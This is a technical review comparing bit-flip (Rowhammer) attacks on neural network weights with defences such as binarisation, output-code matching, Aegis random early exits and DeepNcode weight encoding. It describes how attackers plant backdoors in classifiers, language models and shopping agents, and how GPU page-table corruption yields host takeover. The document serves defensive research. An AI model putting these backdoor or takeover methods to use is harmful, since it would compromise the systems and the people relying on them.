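They did this by corrupting page tables, the records that a processor uses to find where each piece of data sits in physical memory and to keep programs out of each other's data. GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer had also targeted page tables. If a flip changes an address in a page table in the right way, the attacker's program can reach memory that belongs to others, including the page tables themselves. It can then read and write anything on the card. All of these attacks then gained administrator rights on the host computer. GeForge and GDDRHammer could do so only where the operator had switched off the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a graphics card may access, while GPUBreach could do so even with it on.

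The restrictions on position and direction are much looser for this first step. A page-table entry contains 25 address bits, many of which would give the attacker a usable flip. The attacker can also fill a region of memory with suitable entries, whereas a model's weights are fixed. With ECC off, the whole attack, including the search for a usable flip, took Lin and colleagues between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on each of the four cards. With the hammering method of *GPUHammer*, the same attack took about 7 minutes on the A5000 and 22 hours on the A6000.

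With ECC on, finding a suitable error on the A6000 took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. Of the errors found, 26 of the 94 double errors and the single triple error were usable. The double errors gave control of the host only if the operator had disabled the restriction on main memory, while the triple error worked even with the restriction enabled. Lin and colleagues carried out the ECC attack on a card that no one else was using, which made its memory layout easier to predict.

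Once an attacker can write to all of the card's memory, they can change as many weights as they like with ordinary write instructions, without flipping any more bits. Hardening the network raises the number of flips needed to attack the weights directly, but it doesn't change the number needed to gain this access through the page tables. That attack takes one well-placed flip with ECC off, and two or three in the same 16 bytes with ECC on. All 93 million weight bits of the 8-bit ResNet-18 take up less than 12 megabytes, which a graphics card can overwrite in a fraction of a second.

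The number of flips to goal therefore no longer measures safety on a machine where this attack works. An attacker with write access can defeat the codes of Velčický and colleagues by storing valid codes for different weights. Defences that depend on extra classifiers or rotated weights keep those in the same memory, so the attacker can change them too. Reloading the model at intervals doesn't help much either, because an attacker with administrator rights on the host can alter the file on disk.

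No model can reasonably be expected to survive the takeover of the computer it runs on, so raising the number of flips an attacker needs is worthwhile only where something else protects the page tables. Computer architects have proposed integrity checks for page tables. If these worked on GPUs, an attacker would again have to flip weight bits one cell at a time. Lin and colleagues think such schemes could be applied to GPU memory, but note that no one has yet measured how they would affect speed, bandwidth and storage there.

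## What does retraining a model for robustness buy, and what does it cost?

On a machine where something else protects the page tables, an attacker has to change the weights one memory cell at a time. The number of flips this takes depends partly on how the defender trained the model. Özdenizci and Legenstein report in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching* that earlier researchers tried flipping bits during training so that the network would learn to tolerate it, and found that this didn't work for networks with millions of weight bits. Restricting the values a weight can take worked better, at least against attackers who only wanted to ruin accuracy.

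### One bit per weight

*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed training image classifiers with weights that can only be −1 or +1, multiplied by a scale factor. This defence, which later papers call BIN, limits the damage from a flip because no weight can become much larger than the others in its layer.

In the earlier example of an 8-bit layer, flipping a sign bit moved a weight by 1.28. If a typical weight in that layer is 0.2, that change is more than six times the size of the weight. If every weight is instead either −0.2 or +0.2, a flip moves it by 0.4, or twice its size. Every flip in the layer also changes a weight by the same amount, so the attacker no longer has especially powerful sign bits to choose from.

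To get a usable model of this kind, a defender has to make rounding part of the training, because keeping only the sign of each weight in a finished model discards too much information. The training program keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, uses only its sign to compute answers, and adjusts the copy when the answers are wrong.

RA-BNN, a method from 2021, also restricts the numbers that pass between layers to −1 and +1. A flipped weight then affects a neuron's output only if it pushes the neuron's total across zero. RA-BNN also widens the layers during training to recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

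He et al. also proposed a milder alternative, piece-wise clustering, which keeps the 8-bit format. According to *ZeBRA* (2021), a penalty during training pulls the positive weights in each layer towards one value and the negative weights towards another. This leaves fewer weights near zero, where flipping the sign bit would enlarge them.

### More flips, less accuracy

He and colleagues measured how many flips an untargeted attack needed to bring accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With their defence, the attack needed 19.3 times as many flips as on an ordinary ResNet-20, and 480.1 times as many as on an ordinary VGG-11. Wang and colleagues report a range of 40 to 300 times for BIN.

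These multiples partly reflect the attack used, which looks for bits that increase the model's errors in general. *T-BFA* (2020) describes an attack that makes the model give the same answer to every image. With ten categories, that also leaves 10% accuracy, but it took only a seventh as many flips. If the same ratio held for binarised networks, the 386 flips would fall to about 55.

Retraining also lowers clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the two binarisation methods on two classifiers and four sets of images:

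| Images | Model | Accuracy without defence | Loss with BIN (points) | Loss with RA-BNN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet-32 | 92.8% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-32 | 66.1% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 72.9% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | ResNet-32 | 74.8% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| STL-10 | VGG-16 | 79.5% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
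| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | ResNet-32 | 54.6% | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 60.5% | 4.2 | 4.1 |

With both methods, ResNet-32 loses more accuracy than VGG-16 on every set of images. ResNet-32 is much smaller, so it probably has less spare capacity to make up for coarser weights. RA-BNN loses less accuracy than BIN even though it rounds more, probably because its layers are wider.

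Even the smaller losses can matter. BIN lowered VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 points, and the network made about a fifth more mistakes as its error rate rose from 6.4% to 7.7%.

### Why targeted attacks still work

Wang and colleagues report that the TBT backdoor attack needed 206 bit flips on an ordinary model but only 50 on a binarised one to reach a similar success rate. This is the most striking evidence against binarisation, but they don't say which model the result comes from, and their other results are mixed.

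They ran three targeted attacks with 50 flips each on the eight combinations of model and images in the table above. TBT and ProFlip plant backdoors, while TA-LBF makes the model misclassify one chosen image. The next table counts the cases in which the attack success rate on the retrained model was higher than, equal to or lower than the rate on the unprotected one.

| Attack | BIN: higher / equal / lower | RA-BNN: higher / equal / lower |
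|---|---|---|
| TBT | 5 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 5 |
| TA-LBF | 4 / 4 / 0 | 4 / 4 / 0 |
| ProFlip | 4 / 0 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 6 |

BIN made the attack more successful in 13 of the 24 cases and less successful in 7. RA-BNN did slightly better, making the attack more successful in 9 cases and less successful in 11. Neither gave any protection against TA-LBF, which succeeded more than 90% of the time on every retrained model, compared with 52% to 81% on the unprotected VGG-16 models.

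Wang and colleagues don't explain why binarisation can help the attacker, but the way these attacks work suggests a possible reason. Binarisation prevents the large jumps in single weights that untargeted attacks rely on. But a targeted attack only has to raise one class's score above the others on the chosen inputs, and several small changes in the same direction can do that.

TBT and TA-LBF change weights in the last layer, where each class has its own row. When Wang and colleagues carried out TBT physically, all ten flips were in the row for one of the 200 classes. The attacker designs the trigger after studying the model, and can choose a pattern that strongly activates the neurons connected to the altered weights. A small change to each weight can then have a large effect whenever the trigger appears.

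One-bit weights may also reduce the number of flips an attacker needs. Replacing an 8-bit weight with an unrelated value takes four flips on average, while replacing a one-bit weight takes at most one. This would fit the ratio of 206 to 50, but that may be a coincidence. In the physical test on an ordinary 8-bit model, each of the ten flips changed a different weight.

Binarisation did make some other targeted attacks harder. *T-BFA* tests an attack that makes the model mistake one class for another without affecting the remaining classes. The attack needed about five times as many flips on a binarised network and twice as many after piece-wise clustering. It still succeeded more than 97% of the time, with at most tens of flips.

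Tol and colleagues found binarised networks effective against their backdoor attack, but for a different reason. The attack flips at most one bit per memory page, and a binarised model occupies far fewer pages. A million weights fill 245 pages at 8 bits each but only 31 at one bit each, so the attacker can run out of pages before making enough flips. Tol and colleagues warn that this may not stop attacks without the same physical limits. Wang and colleagues used a method in their physical test that can flip several bits in one page.

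Piece-wise clustering did not protect a ResNet-32 from the attack by Tol and colleagues. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), another targeted attack needed more flips after clustering but still succeeded every time. Clustering also lowered the model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%.

### Changing what the last layer produces

In 2022, Özdenizci and Legenstein proposed a defence called output-code matching. A standard classifier has one output per class, each with its own row of weights in the last layer, so an attacker can raise the score for "cat" without affecting "dog" or "ship". Output-code matching instead gives each class a code made of −1s and +1s. The network is trained to produce the code for the correct class, and the system picks the class whose code best matches the outputs.

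The match score is the sum of each output multiplied by the corresponding number in the code. In an invented example with four classes, the network outputs 0.9, −0.8, 0.9 and −0.9 for a picture of a dog. The attacker then changes the second output to +0.8.

| Class | Code | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Dog | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Ship | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
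| Truck | +1, −1, −1, +1 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

"Dog" still scores highest, although the attacker completely reversed one output. Any two codes differ in half their positions, so the attacker would also have to reverse the fourth output to match the code for "cat". Every class uses every output, so the same changes also disturb the scores for other pictures. The attack therefore takes more flips and is harder to hide.

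Özdenizci and Legenstein tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-50, against an attacker who knew the codes. Attacks that misclassified one class without disturbing the rest needed up to 20 times as many flips as on an ordinary network, and up to five times as many as after piece-wise clustering. They had to adapt the single-image attack, TA-LBF, because it works on separate class scores that their network doesn't have. The adapted attack did not succeed on the larger networks even without the new defence, so the TA-LBF results cover only a small model on CIFAR-10.

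The defender can replace the last layer of a finished model and then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for less time than a new network would need. This is less demanding than BIN, but it still changes the original weights and requires suitable data.

### Cheap substitutes on language models

The last layer of a language model also has a separate row for each token (a word or word fragment) that the model can produce. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks only the row for the token that ends an answer. If that token's score falls, the model keeps writing. The relative probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, which helps the text remain plausible. In ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, one to four flips made at least 90% of answers run to the 2,048-token limit.

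Yan and colleagues tested this attack against two defences. The first was fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers to adjust the model's weights. This was meant to shift the critical bits away from the positions the attacker had found.

The second was a simple form of weight reconstruction. The original 2020 method spreads the effect of a few altered weights over many. Yan and colleagues instead clipped each layer's weights to their initial range while the model ran. The table shows the share of answers that reached the length limit.

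| Model | Usual answer length | No defence | Fine-tuning | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 206 tokens | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | 260 tokens | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 384 tokens | 99% | 94% | 79% |

Fine-tuning helped Llama most, but its answers still averaged 1,775 tokens, almost seven times the usual length. The test may have favoured this defence, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on the full Alpaca collection of instructions and answers and took their 100 test prompts from the same collection. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could also search for new bits to flip.

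Clipping had little or no effect on two of the models. In the paper's main results, the figure for Qwen is 98% both with clipping and without any defence. One likely reason is that the largest weight usually sets the scale in an 8-bit model, so a flipped weight can barely leave the original range. Clipping should help floating-point models more, since a single flip can produce an enormous weight.

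These results are weak evidence of how well full retraining would protect a language model, because neither defence changed the format of the weights or the structure of the output layer.

### The cost of starting again

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, or about 7 × 10²³ operations for 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. A thousand graphics processors, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need about three weeks. This is a rough estimate for ordinary training, and training with binarised weights could take more or less. Retraining is still a large expense for an operator who downloaded the finished model for free.

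The operator may also lack the training data, because companies that release a model's weights often keep that data private. The operator could retrain on other data, but the model might lose some abilities.

A retrained model also needs to be tested again. Two classifiers with 92% accuracy can make different mistakes, so an operator who has checked one for a medical or driving task can't assume the results apply to the other. For a language model, this could mean repeating tests of both its capabilities and its refusals. The operator would have to pay for retraining and testing again whenever the developer released a new version.

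By 2023, Wang and colleagues had rejected binarisation because of the computation it requires, the accuracy it loses and its weakness against targeted attacks. They therefore required that a defence leave the original parameters unchanged.

### Three meanings of "without retraining"

Papers that promise to avoid retraining can mean quite different things:

| Meaning | Example | Original weights | Training data |
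|---|---|---|---|
| No training from scratch | Output-code matching | Change during fine-tuning | Needed |
| No training of the original model | Aegis, which trains extra exits | Stay frozen | Needed |
| No training at all | Extra copies of sensitive numbers | Stay as they are | Not needed |

Freezing the original weights still leaves considerable training to do. Wang and colleagues report that training the exits for Aegis was 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the whole model. They estimate that it would take less than 10% of the original training effort if the defender accepts an accuracy loss of about 2%. That is manageable for a small image classifier, but most operators could not afford a tenth of the original training cost of a large language model. The defended system also needs new tests, because some answers now come from the added exits.

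Defences that involve no training need neither data nor training time. Some re-encode or rotate the stored weights, while others only add protection around them. *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024) uses the second approach for biases and the other high-precision numbers that CoarseHammer attacks.

Abumandour's defence stores three copies of each of these numbers to correct errors. It slowed the models by 0.3% on average and added 3.7% to their size, or 8.2% in the worst case. The overhead is small because the defence covers only a small part of the model. The 8-bit weights have no extra copies, so an attacker who knows them can still search them for the most damaging bits.

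## How can extra exits protect a model whose weights are left alone?

TBT and TA-LBF, two of the targeted attacks that binarisation failed to stop, change only the last layer of a network. ProFlip can change any layer, but it picks bits for their effect on the last layer's output. Wang and colleagues designed Aegis to exploit this reliance on the last layer. It leaves every original weight unchanged and adds small classifiers at earlier layers, so that most inputs get an answer before they reach the last one.

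### Answering early

An image classifier normally passes a picture through all its layers before classifying it. Aegis starts from a 2019 design called the shallow-deep network, which saves time and energy by classifying easy pictures before they reach the last layer. After each hidden layer, the defender attaches an exit, a two-layer classifier that reads the hidden layer's output and gives each class a probability. If the highest probability, called the exit's confidence, is above a set threshold, the system returns that class and skips the remaining layers.

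Early exits disrupt a backdoor in the last layer because most inputs leave the network before reaching the altered weights. The trigger may also stop working, because it is tuned to the neurons that feed the last layer, and an exit halfway through the network takes its input from different neurons.

An attacker who knows about the exits can find out which ones are used most, though. When Wang and colleagues added fixed exits to a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, more than 75% of the images left through three of them, so an attacker could concentrate on those three. Flips in an early layer are also a problem because they distort the input to every later exit.

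### Drawing the exits at random

For each input, Aegis draws q exits at random from a set that includes the original last layer. The system checks them in order, starting with the one nearest the input, and returns the first answer whose confidence is above the threshold. If no answer is above it, the system returns the one from the deepest drawn exit.

Suppose a network has eight exits, counting its original last layer as exit 8, and the threshold is 0.95. These are invented confidences for a picture of a dog:

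| Exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With fixed exits, exit 5 would answer every time. With q = 3, the system might draw exits 2, 5 and 7. Exit 2 isn't confident enough, so exit 5 answers. If the same picture comes in again and the system draws exits 4, 6 and 8, exit 4 just misses the threshold, so exit 6 answers. If it draws exits 1, 2 and 3, none is confident enough, so exit 3 answers with a confidence of only 0.78 and is more likely to be wrong.

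Three exits can be drawn in 56 ways. Exit 5 provides the answer in 21 of them and the original last layer in 6. Corrupting only the last layer would therefore affect the answer for this picture about 11% of the time, while corrupting only the classifier at exit 5 would affect it about 38% of the time.

A smaller q makes the answering exit harder to predict, but it also makes it likelier that no drawn exit is confident. The same eight confidences give these figures:

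| Exits drawn (q) | Answers from the busiest exit | Answers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 7% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues set q between 3 and 5 and the threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the model and the images. They chose the values on training data, without any particular attack in mind, to spread the answers evenly over the exits and keep accuracy high. The exact choice didn't matter much within that range. On a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, moving q from 3 to 2 or 4 changed the attack success rates by at most about two percentage points. Wang and colleagues warn that a careless choice, such as q = 8 with a threshold of 0.7, would make most images exit at the shallow layers, which lowers accuracy and gives the attacker heavily used exits to target.

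The even spread also depends on how hard the images are. In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, a course project at the University of Toronto, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested the defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most networks classify easily. The answers bunched in the early exits, especially on ResNet-32. The example above suggests why. If a digit is so clear that all eight exits are confident, the first exit drawn always answers, and with q = 3 the first three exits give 82% of the answers. Saragih and colleagues call the evenness "a fragile balancing act" between this pull towards early exits and the difficulty of the images. They infer that an attacker who knows what kind of images a model handles would have an easier time, but they didn't test such an attack.

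### Training the exits on a damaged copy

Random exits don't help much if flipped bits in an early layer have already distorted the signal. Aegis therefore trains its exits to cope with distorted signals:

1. The defender copies the finished model and calculates how strongly its error on clean training pictures responds to each bit.
2. The defender flips the most influential bits in the copy, recalculates, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.
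3. Each training picture goes through both the original and the damaged copy. The exits learn to give the correct label from either version of the hidden layers' output, while the original weights stay frozen.

This procedure doesn't assume a particular attack. It flips the bits that matter most for ordinary accuracy, whereas a backdoor attack flips bits that change the answer only when the trigger is present, so the damaged copy only roughly resembles a model with a backdoor.

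Wang and colleagues tested how much training on damaged copies adds by running ProFlip with 50 flips against random exits, with and without that training. Across eight combinations of model and images, ProFlip's average success rate was 29% without the training and 22% with it. When the attacker knew about the defence, the averages were 46% and 37%. Against fixed exits, the averages were 53% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 75% when the attacker did, so choosing exits at random helped considerably more than the training.

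The outside test casts some doubt on whether the simulated damage is needed. Saragih and colleagues compared three ways of training the exits: on clean digits, on the outputs of a damaged copy, and on digits they had rotated, shifted, scaled, blurred or partly erased. They then ran the ordinary ProFlip attack with 50 flips. The table shows its success rates.

| Original model | Clean digits only | Damaged copy | Altered digits |
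|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on MNIST | 34.9% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| VGG-16 trained on MNIST | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 | 15.2% | 14.4% | 10.6% |

Altered digits did better than the damaged copy in all four groups, and they are much simpler to produce. But most of the differences are small, and there was little left to improve, since with ten digits a model that guessed at random would give the attacker's answer about 10% of the time. The comparison also has no undefended model, so it doesn't measure how much protection the exits themselves gave.

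### Fifty flips, with and without knowledge of the defence

The main tests covered ResNet-32 and VGG-16 on the four image datasets that Wang and colleagues had used for binarisation, giving eight cases per attack. Each attacker was allowed 50 bit flips. The percentages in the table are simple averages of the eight published success rates, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed exits | Aegis | Fixed exits, attacker knows | Aegis, attacker knows |
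|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% (64–100) | 38% (9–66) | 17% (10–36) | 72% (35–96) | 41% (27–58) |
| TA-LBF | 81% (52–100) | 26% (0–71) | 10% (0–20) | 93% (78–100) | 31% (10–61) |
| ProFlip | 88% (77–99) | 53% (20–75) | 22% (16–34) | 75% (58–92) | 37% (26–44) |

Fixed exits seem to work reasonably well until the attacker takes them into account. Against an attacker who did, they were no better than an undefended model in 12 of the 24 cases, and worse in 9 of those 12. Aegis did better than the undefended model in all 24. This is good evidence that the random draw helps, since the fixed exits had the same structure and settings.

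Knowing about the defence still helps an attacker a great deal. According to the abstract of the Aegis paper, the defence cuts attack success by a factor of 5 to 10. In the averages above, the factor is between 4 and 8.5 for attackers who ignore the defence, but only between 2 and 2.6 for those who plan around it. The results also vary widely. A defence-aware attacker using TA-LBF against a ResNet-32 succeeded 10% of the time on STL-10 and 61% on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have ten classes and the undefended success rate was 100% on both.

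Aegis helped least with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where defence-aware TA-LBF still succeeded 50.3% of the time. The paper gives two success rates for the same attack on the undefended model, 57.6% in one table and 70.2% in another, so Aegis lowered the rate by about 7 or 20 percentage points, depending on which table is right.

In the defence-aware attacks, the attacker searches for bits that push all the exits towards the attacker's answer at once, which takes more flips. TBT normally changes about ten weights in the last layer, and Wang and colleagues explain that the attacker would have to do the same at every exit. With 15 exits, that means changing about 150 weights, with at least one flip each. A full version of this attack is therefore impossible within the 50-flip limit, and the success rates in the last column could rise considerably if more flips were allowed.

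Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who uses ProFlip only on the first three hidden layers, since damage there reaches nearly every exit. This attack succeeded more often than the other defence-aware version of ProFlip in six of the eight cases, though they judge it ineffective. On STL-10 with VGG-16, its success rate was 51.7%, against 34.5% for the other version. It lowered clean accuracy by between 6 and 28 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the original attack, and they argue that such a fall would reveal the attacker. That is probably right for the larger falls. In the STL-10 case, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, which an operator would notice only by regularly testing the model on pictures with known answers.

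### Did Aegis defeat an attacker with 500 flips?

Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 500 flips on one combination, VGG-16 with CIFAR-100. The TBT and TA-LBF attacks stayed below 13% when the attacker ignored the defence. This is limited evidence of protection, because both attacks make all their flips in the last layer. Aegis sends only a small share of the pictures there, and further damage to that layer can't affect the pictures that exit earlier.

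ProFlip is the more informative test because it can use its extra flips anywhere in the network. Aegis clearly slowed this attack, which reached only 58.3% after 500 flips. The attack reached almost 100% with 200 to 300 flips against fixed exits, and 100% with far fewer than 500 against the other defences.

In the paper's introduction, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that ProFlip needs 35 times as many flips against Aegis for a similar success rate. They don't give the two flip counts behind that figure, name the model or say whether the attacker knew about the defence. If the figure comes from the 500-flip test, the undefended VGG-16 must have reached about 58% after 14 flips, which is plausible but which readers can't check.

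The Aegis paper also describes the defence as "able to defeat" an attacker with 500 flips, but its results don't support "defeat". An attacker unaware of Aegis succeeded more than half the time. For attackers who knew about it, the text says only that, at every larger flip count, they had a lower success rate against Aegis than against the alternatives. That rate could still be high. "Mitigate", the word in the paper's title, fits the evidence much better. The difference matters more now that ROBBIN has come close to 500 flips on real hardware.

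The risk from a given success rate depends on how often the attacker can try. Aegis draws new exits for every input, so an attack that fails on a picture once may succeed on the same picture the next time. Defence-aware ProFlip succeeds 37% of the time on average. If each attempt independently had that chance, five attempts would give the attacker a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, because some pictures will resist the attack at nearly every exit and others at almost none. The random draw can also help the defender. A system that classifies the same road sign in many video frames could take the majority answer, and an attack that succeeds 37% of the time would then usually fail. The published tests cover only single answers.

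Aegis wasn't designed for untargeted attacks, but it did help against them, though much more for some models than others. Wang and colleagues counted the flips needed to reduce each of the eight models to guessing. Aegis raised the number from 7 to 269 for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and from 117 to 3,068 for VGG-16 on STL-10. In the other six cases, the number rose by a factor of two to five. In one of these it rose from 13 to 39, so an attacker who can make 50 flips would still ruin that model.

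### How non-intrusive is it?

Wang and colleagues call Aegis non-intrusive, and it meets their own narrow requirement because it changes none of the original weights. A defender could remove the exits and recover the original model exactly, which binarisation and output-code matching don't allow.

The requirement was meant to spare defenders the time and data that retraining takes, and this aim is harder to meet. Aegis trains its exits on the original training set, so a defender who has only the finished weights cannot add the exits. Training them still takes 12% to 31% of the original training time, based on the reported speed-up of 3.2 to 8.2 times. The defender must also choose q and the threshold again for each model and kind of image.

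The data requirement may be less strict than it looks. Saragih and colleagues froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained exits on MNIST digits. When the exits were trained on a damaged copy of the network, the resulting systems classified 97.8% of digits correctly on ResNet-32 and 90.2% on VGG-16. A defender might therefore be able to train exits on labelled images for the task other than those used to train the network. However, digits are very easy to classify, and this result does not show that substitute data would work for tasks such as classifying medical scans.

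Aegis also changes what the operator deploys. Most answers come from classifiers that weren't part of the original model, and the program that runs the model has to pick exits at random and stop early. Yan and colleagues list Aegis among the defences that require significant changes to a model's weights or design, and say that such changes are often difficult for models already in use. Two of the paper's three authors had also worked on Aegis, so the criticism comes partly from its own developers. The paper also compares defences, but its figures for Aegis are identical to those Wang and colleagues had published, so the comparison isn't independent evidence that Aegis protects models.

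"Weight-preserving" would be a more accurate label. Preserving the weights helps an operator who must be able to restore a certified model unchanged, but the operator can't simply switch the defence on.

### Models other than small image classifiers

The published tests of Aegis cover only ResNet-32 and VGG-16, on datasets with images of at most 96 by 96 pixels and no more than 200 classes. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work for floating-point weights as well, but they left testing this to future work.

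Attacks have moved on to other kinds of model. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* (Wang et al., 2025) targets vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic architecture as language models. Its first author also led the work on Aegis. With 50 flips, the attack planted backdoors that worked more than 90% of the time on all the models tested. The attack changes scale factors, so a single flip can alter a large part of a layer. Every exit after that layer would then receive a distorted signal, which is the situation random exits handle worst.

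Aegis works best against attacks that concentrate on the last layer, but an attack on a language model doesn't have to. Guo and colleagues repeated their attack on Qwen3-8B while leaving the last layer untouched, as if a defender had fully protected it. They could still plant false answers, though they needed slightly more flips. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* compared two attacks on six undefended language models working as shopping assistants. TBT, which targets the last layer, succeeded between 0% and 56% of the time, while Flip-Agent, a new attack that searches the whole model, succeeded between 93% and 99% of the time. Last-layer attacks, which early exits avoid most easily, are therefore the weaker threat to these models.

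Exits for a language model would also be much larger, because each one would need its own row of weights for every token. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 weights per row, each exit would have about 520 million weights, so ten exits would add more than 5 billion weights to a model with 8 billion. The exits could share an output layer to save space, but an attacker who changed that layer would affect every exit.

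## How can stored weights be re-encoded, rotated or moved to blunt the attack?

Aegis doesn't change the original weights, but the defender needs labelled data to train its exits. Someone who has only a finished model can use defences that need no training, three of which hinder the attacker in different ways. DeepNcode stores each weight in a code, so changing one weight takes several flips. Rotated Robustness spreads the influence of the most sensitive weights over many others, so each flip does less harm. ObfusBFA moves the weights to unpredictable positions in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which bits to flip.

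### Storing weights as codewords

In an ordinary 8-bit weight, all 256 bit patterns are valid, so any flip produces another valid weight. DeepNcode uses longer patterns, most of which don't represent any weight. Those that do are called codewords.

The simplest example is to store 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Flipping one bit of 00 gives 01 or 10, neither of which represents a value, so an attacker has to flip both bits to turn the 0 into a 1. The minimum distance of a code, d, is the smallest number of positions in which any two of its codewords differ, which is 2 in this example. An attacker who makes fewer than d flips can't turn one codeword into another.

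For 4-bit weights, which range from −8 to 7, Velčický and colleagues offer a 7-bit code with a minimum distance of 3. It stores 5 as 0101110 and −3 as 1010001, which differ in all seven positions. In ordinary storage, these two values differ only in the sign bit, so one flip turns 5 into −3. Because published attacks mostly flip sign bits, they assigned the most distant codewords to pairs of values that differ only in that bit. For 8-bit weights, they use codewords of 12, 13 or 14 bits, with minimum distances of 3, 4 and 4 respectively.

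### What the measured gains count

The table shows the average number of flips for some of the attacks on 8-bit models, with and without the 12-bit code.

| Model and images | Attack | Ordinary storage | 12-bit code | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | TA-LBF (one chosen image) | 6.2 | 74.2 | 11.9 times |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 19.0 | 222.7 | 11.7 times |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Untargeted | 104.5 | 1,040.1 | 10.0 times |
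| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Untargeted | 428.1 | 3,206.2 | 7.5 times |

Re-encoding helps less against some untargeted attacks because they often flip several bits of the same weight. In the 4-bit models, about 20% of the weights that the untargeted attack altered had more than one flipped bit, compared with less than 1% for the targeted attacks. Changing a 12-bit codeword takes at most 12 flips, so a weight change that already took two flips needs at most six times as many after re-encoding.

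Velčický and colleagues derived these figures from attacks on ordinary models, not encoded ones. They recorded which weights had changed and to what values, then calculated how many bit flips the same changes would take in each code. The results therefore describe an attacker who chooses changes that need few flips in ordinary storage, then makes those same changes in the code. An attacker who knew about the code would instead look for changes that need few flips in it.

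### Would the margin survive a better attack?

The claim by Velčický and colleagues that the margin will hold against attacks not yet invented goes further than the code can guarantee. What the code does guarantee is that every altered weight costs the attacker at least d flips, however clever the search. That is not the same as a fixed multiple of the flips needed on an unprotected model, because some changes take several flips in ordinary storage too. Here are some examples for 4-bit weights and the 7-bit code:

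| Change | Flips in ordinary storage | Flips in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to −3 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 to −8 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 to −8 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 to −7 | 2 | 3 |
| −8 to 7 | 4 | 3 |

With the code, changing 5 to −8 takes 3 flips, while the smaller jump from 5 to −3 takes 7. Changing 0 to −7 also takes 3 flips and does nearly as much damage as changing it to −8, which takes 7. The jump from −8 to 7 takes fewer flips with the code than without it. An attacker who chooses changes that need fewer flips might need only three times as many flips as before, rather than the seven times that the published figures suggest.

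The gap between the measured and guaranteed increases in flips could be wider for 8-bit weights, because the measured increase is about twelvefold and the shortest code still has a minimum distance of 3. The TA-LBF attack on ResNet-20 that needed the fewest flips took 2 in ordinary storage and 24 in the 12-bit code. If that attack altered two weights, the guaranteed minimum is only 6 flips. How much damage an attacker can do with 3-flip changes depends on which values are close together in the code, and only a new search on the encoded model would show that.

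The flip counts may understate the protection, because all the flips for one weight have to fall within the same 12 bits or so. Those bits are nearly always in the same memory page, and it is hard to flip several specific bits in one page. The attacker can make the flips one at a time instead, but then the stored word is invalid until the last flip is made.

### What happens to an invalid word

The system must decode the weights before using them, and an invalid word shows that the stored weights have changed. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding the weights every few seconds and raising an alarm if any word is invalid. An attacker would have to finish all the flips in a word between two checks to avoid the alarm.

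This looks feasible for the defender. Velčický and colleagues cite a rate of 0.31 flips per second from an earlier Rowhammer attack. At that rate, three flips take about 10 seconds, and the 74 flips of the average TA-LBF attack on the 8-bit ResNet-20 would take about four minutes. They give 23 seconds for the 74 flips, apparently because they multiplied by the rate instead of dividing by it, so the case for the alarm is stronger than they claim.

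Repairing invalid words automatically would be a mistake with the 7-bit code. Each of its 128 patterns is either a codeword or one flip away from exactly one codeword, so a decoder would change every invalid word to the nearest codeword. After any two flips, the nearest codeword is no longer the original, and the decoder would produce the wrong weight. An attacker could then change a weight undetected with two flips instead of three.

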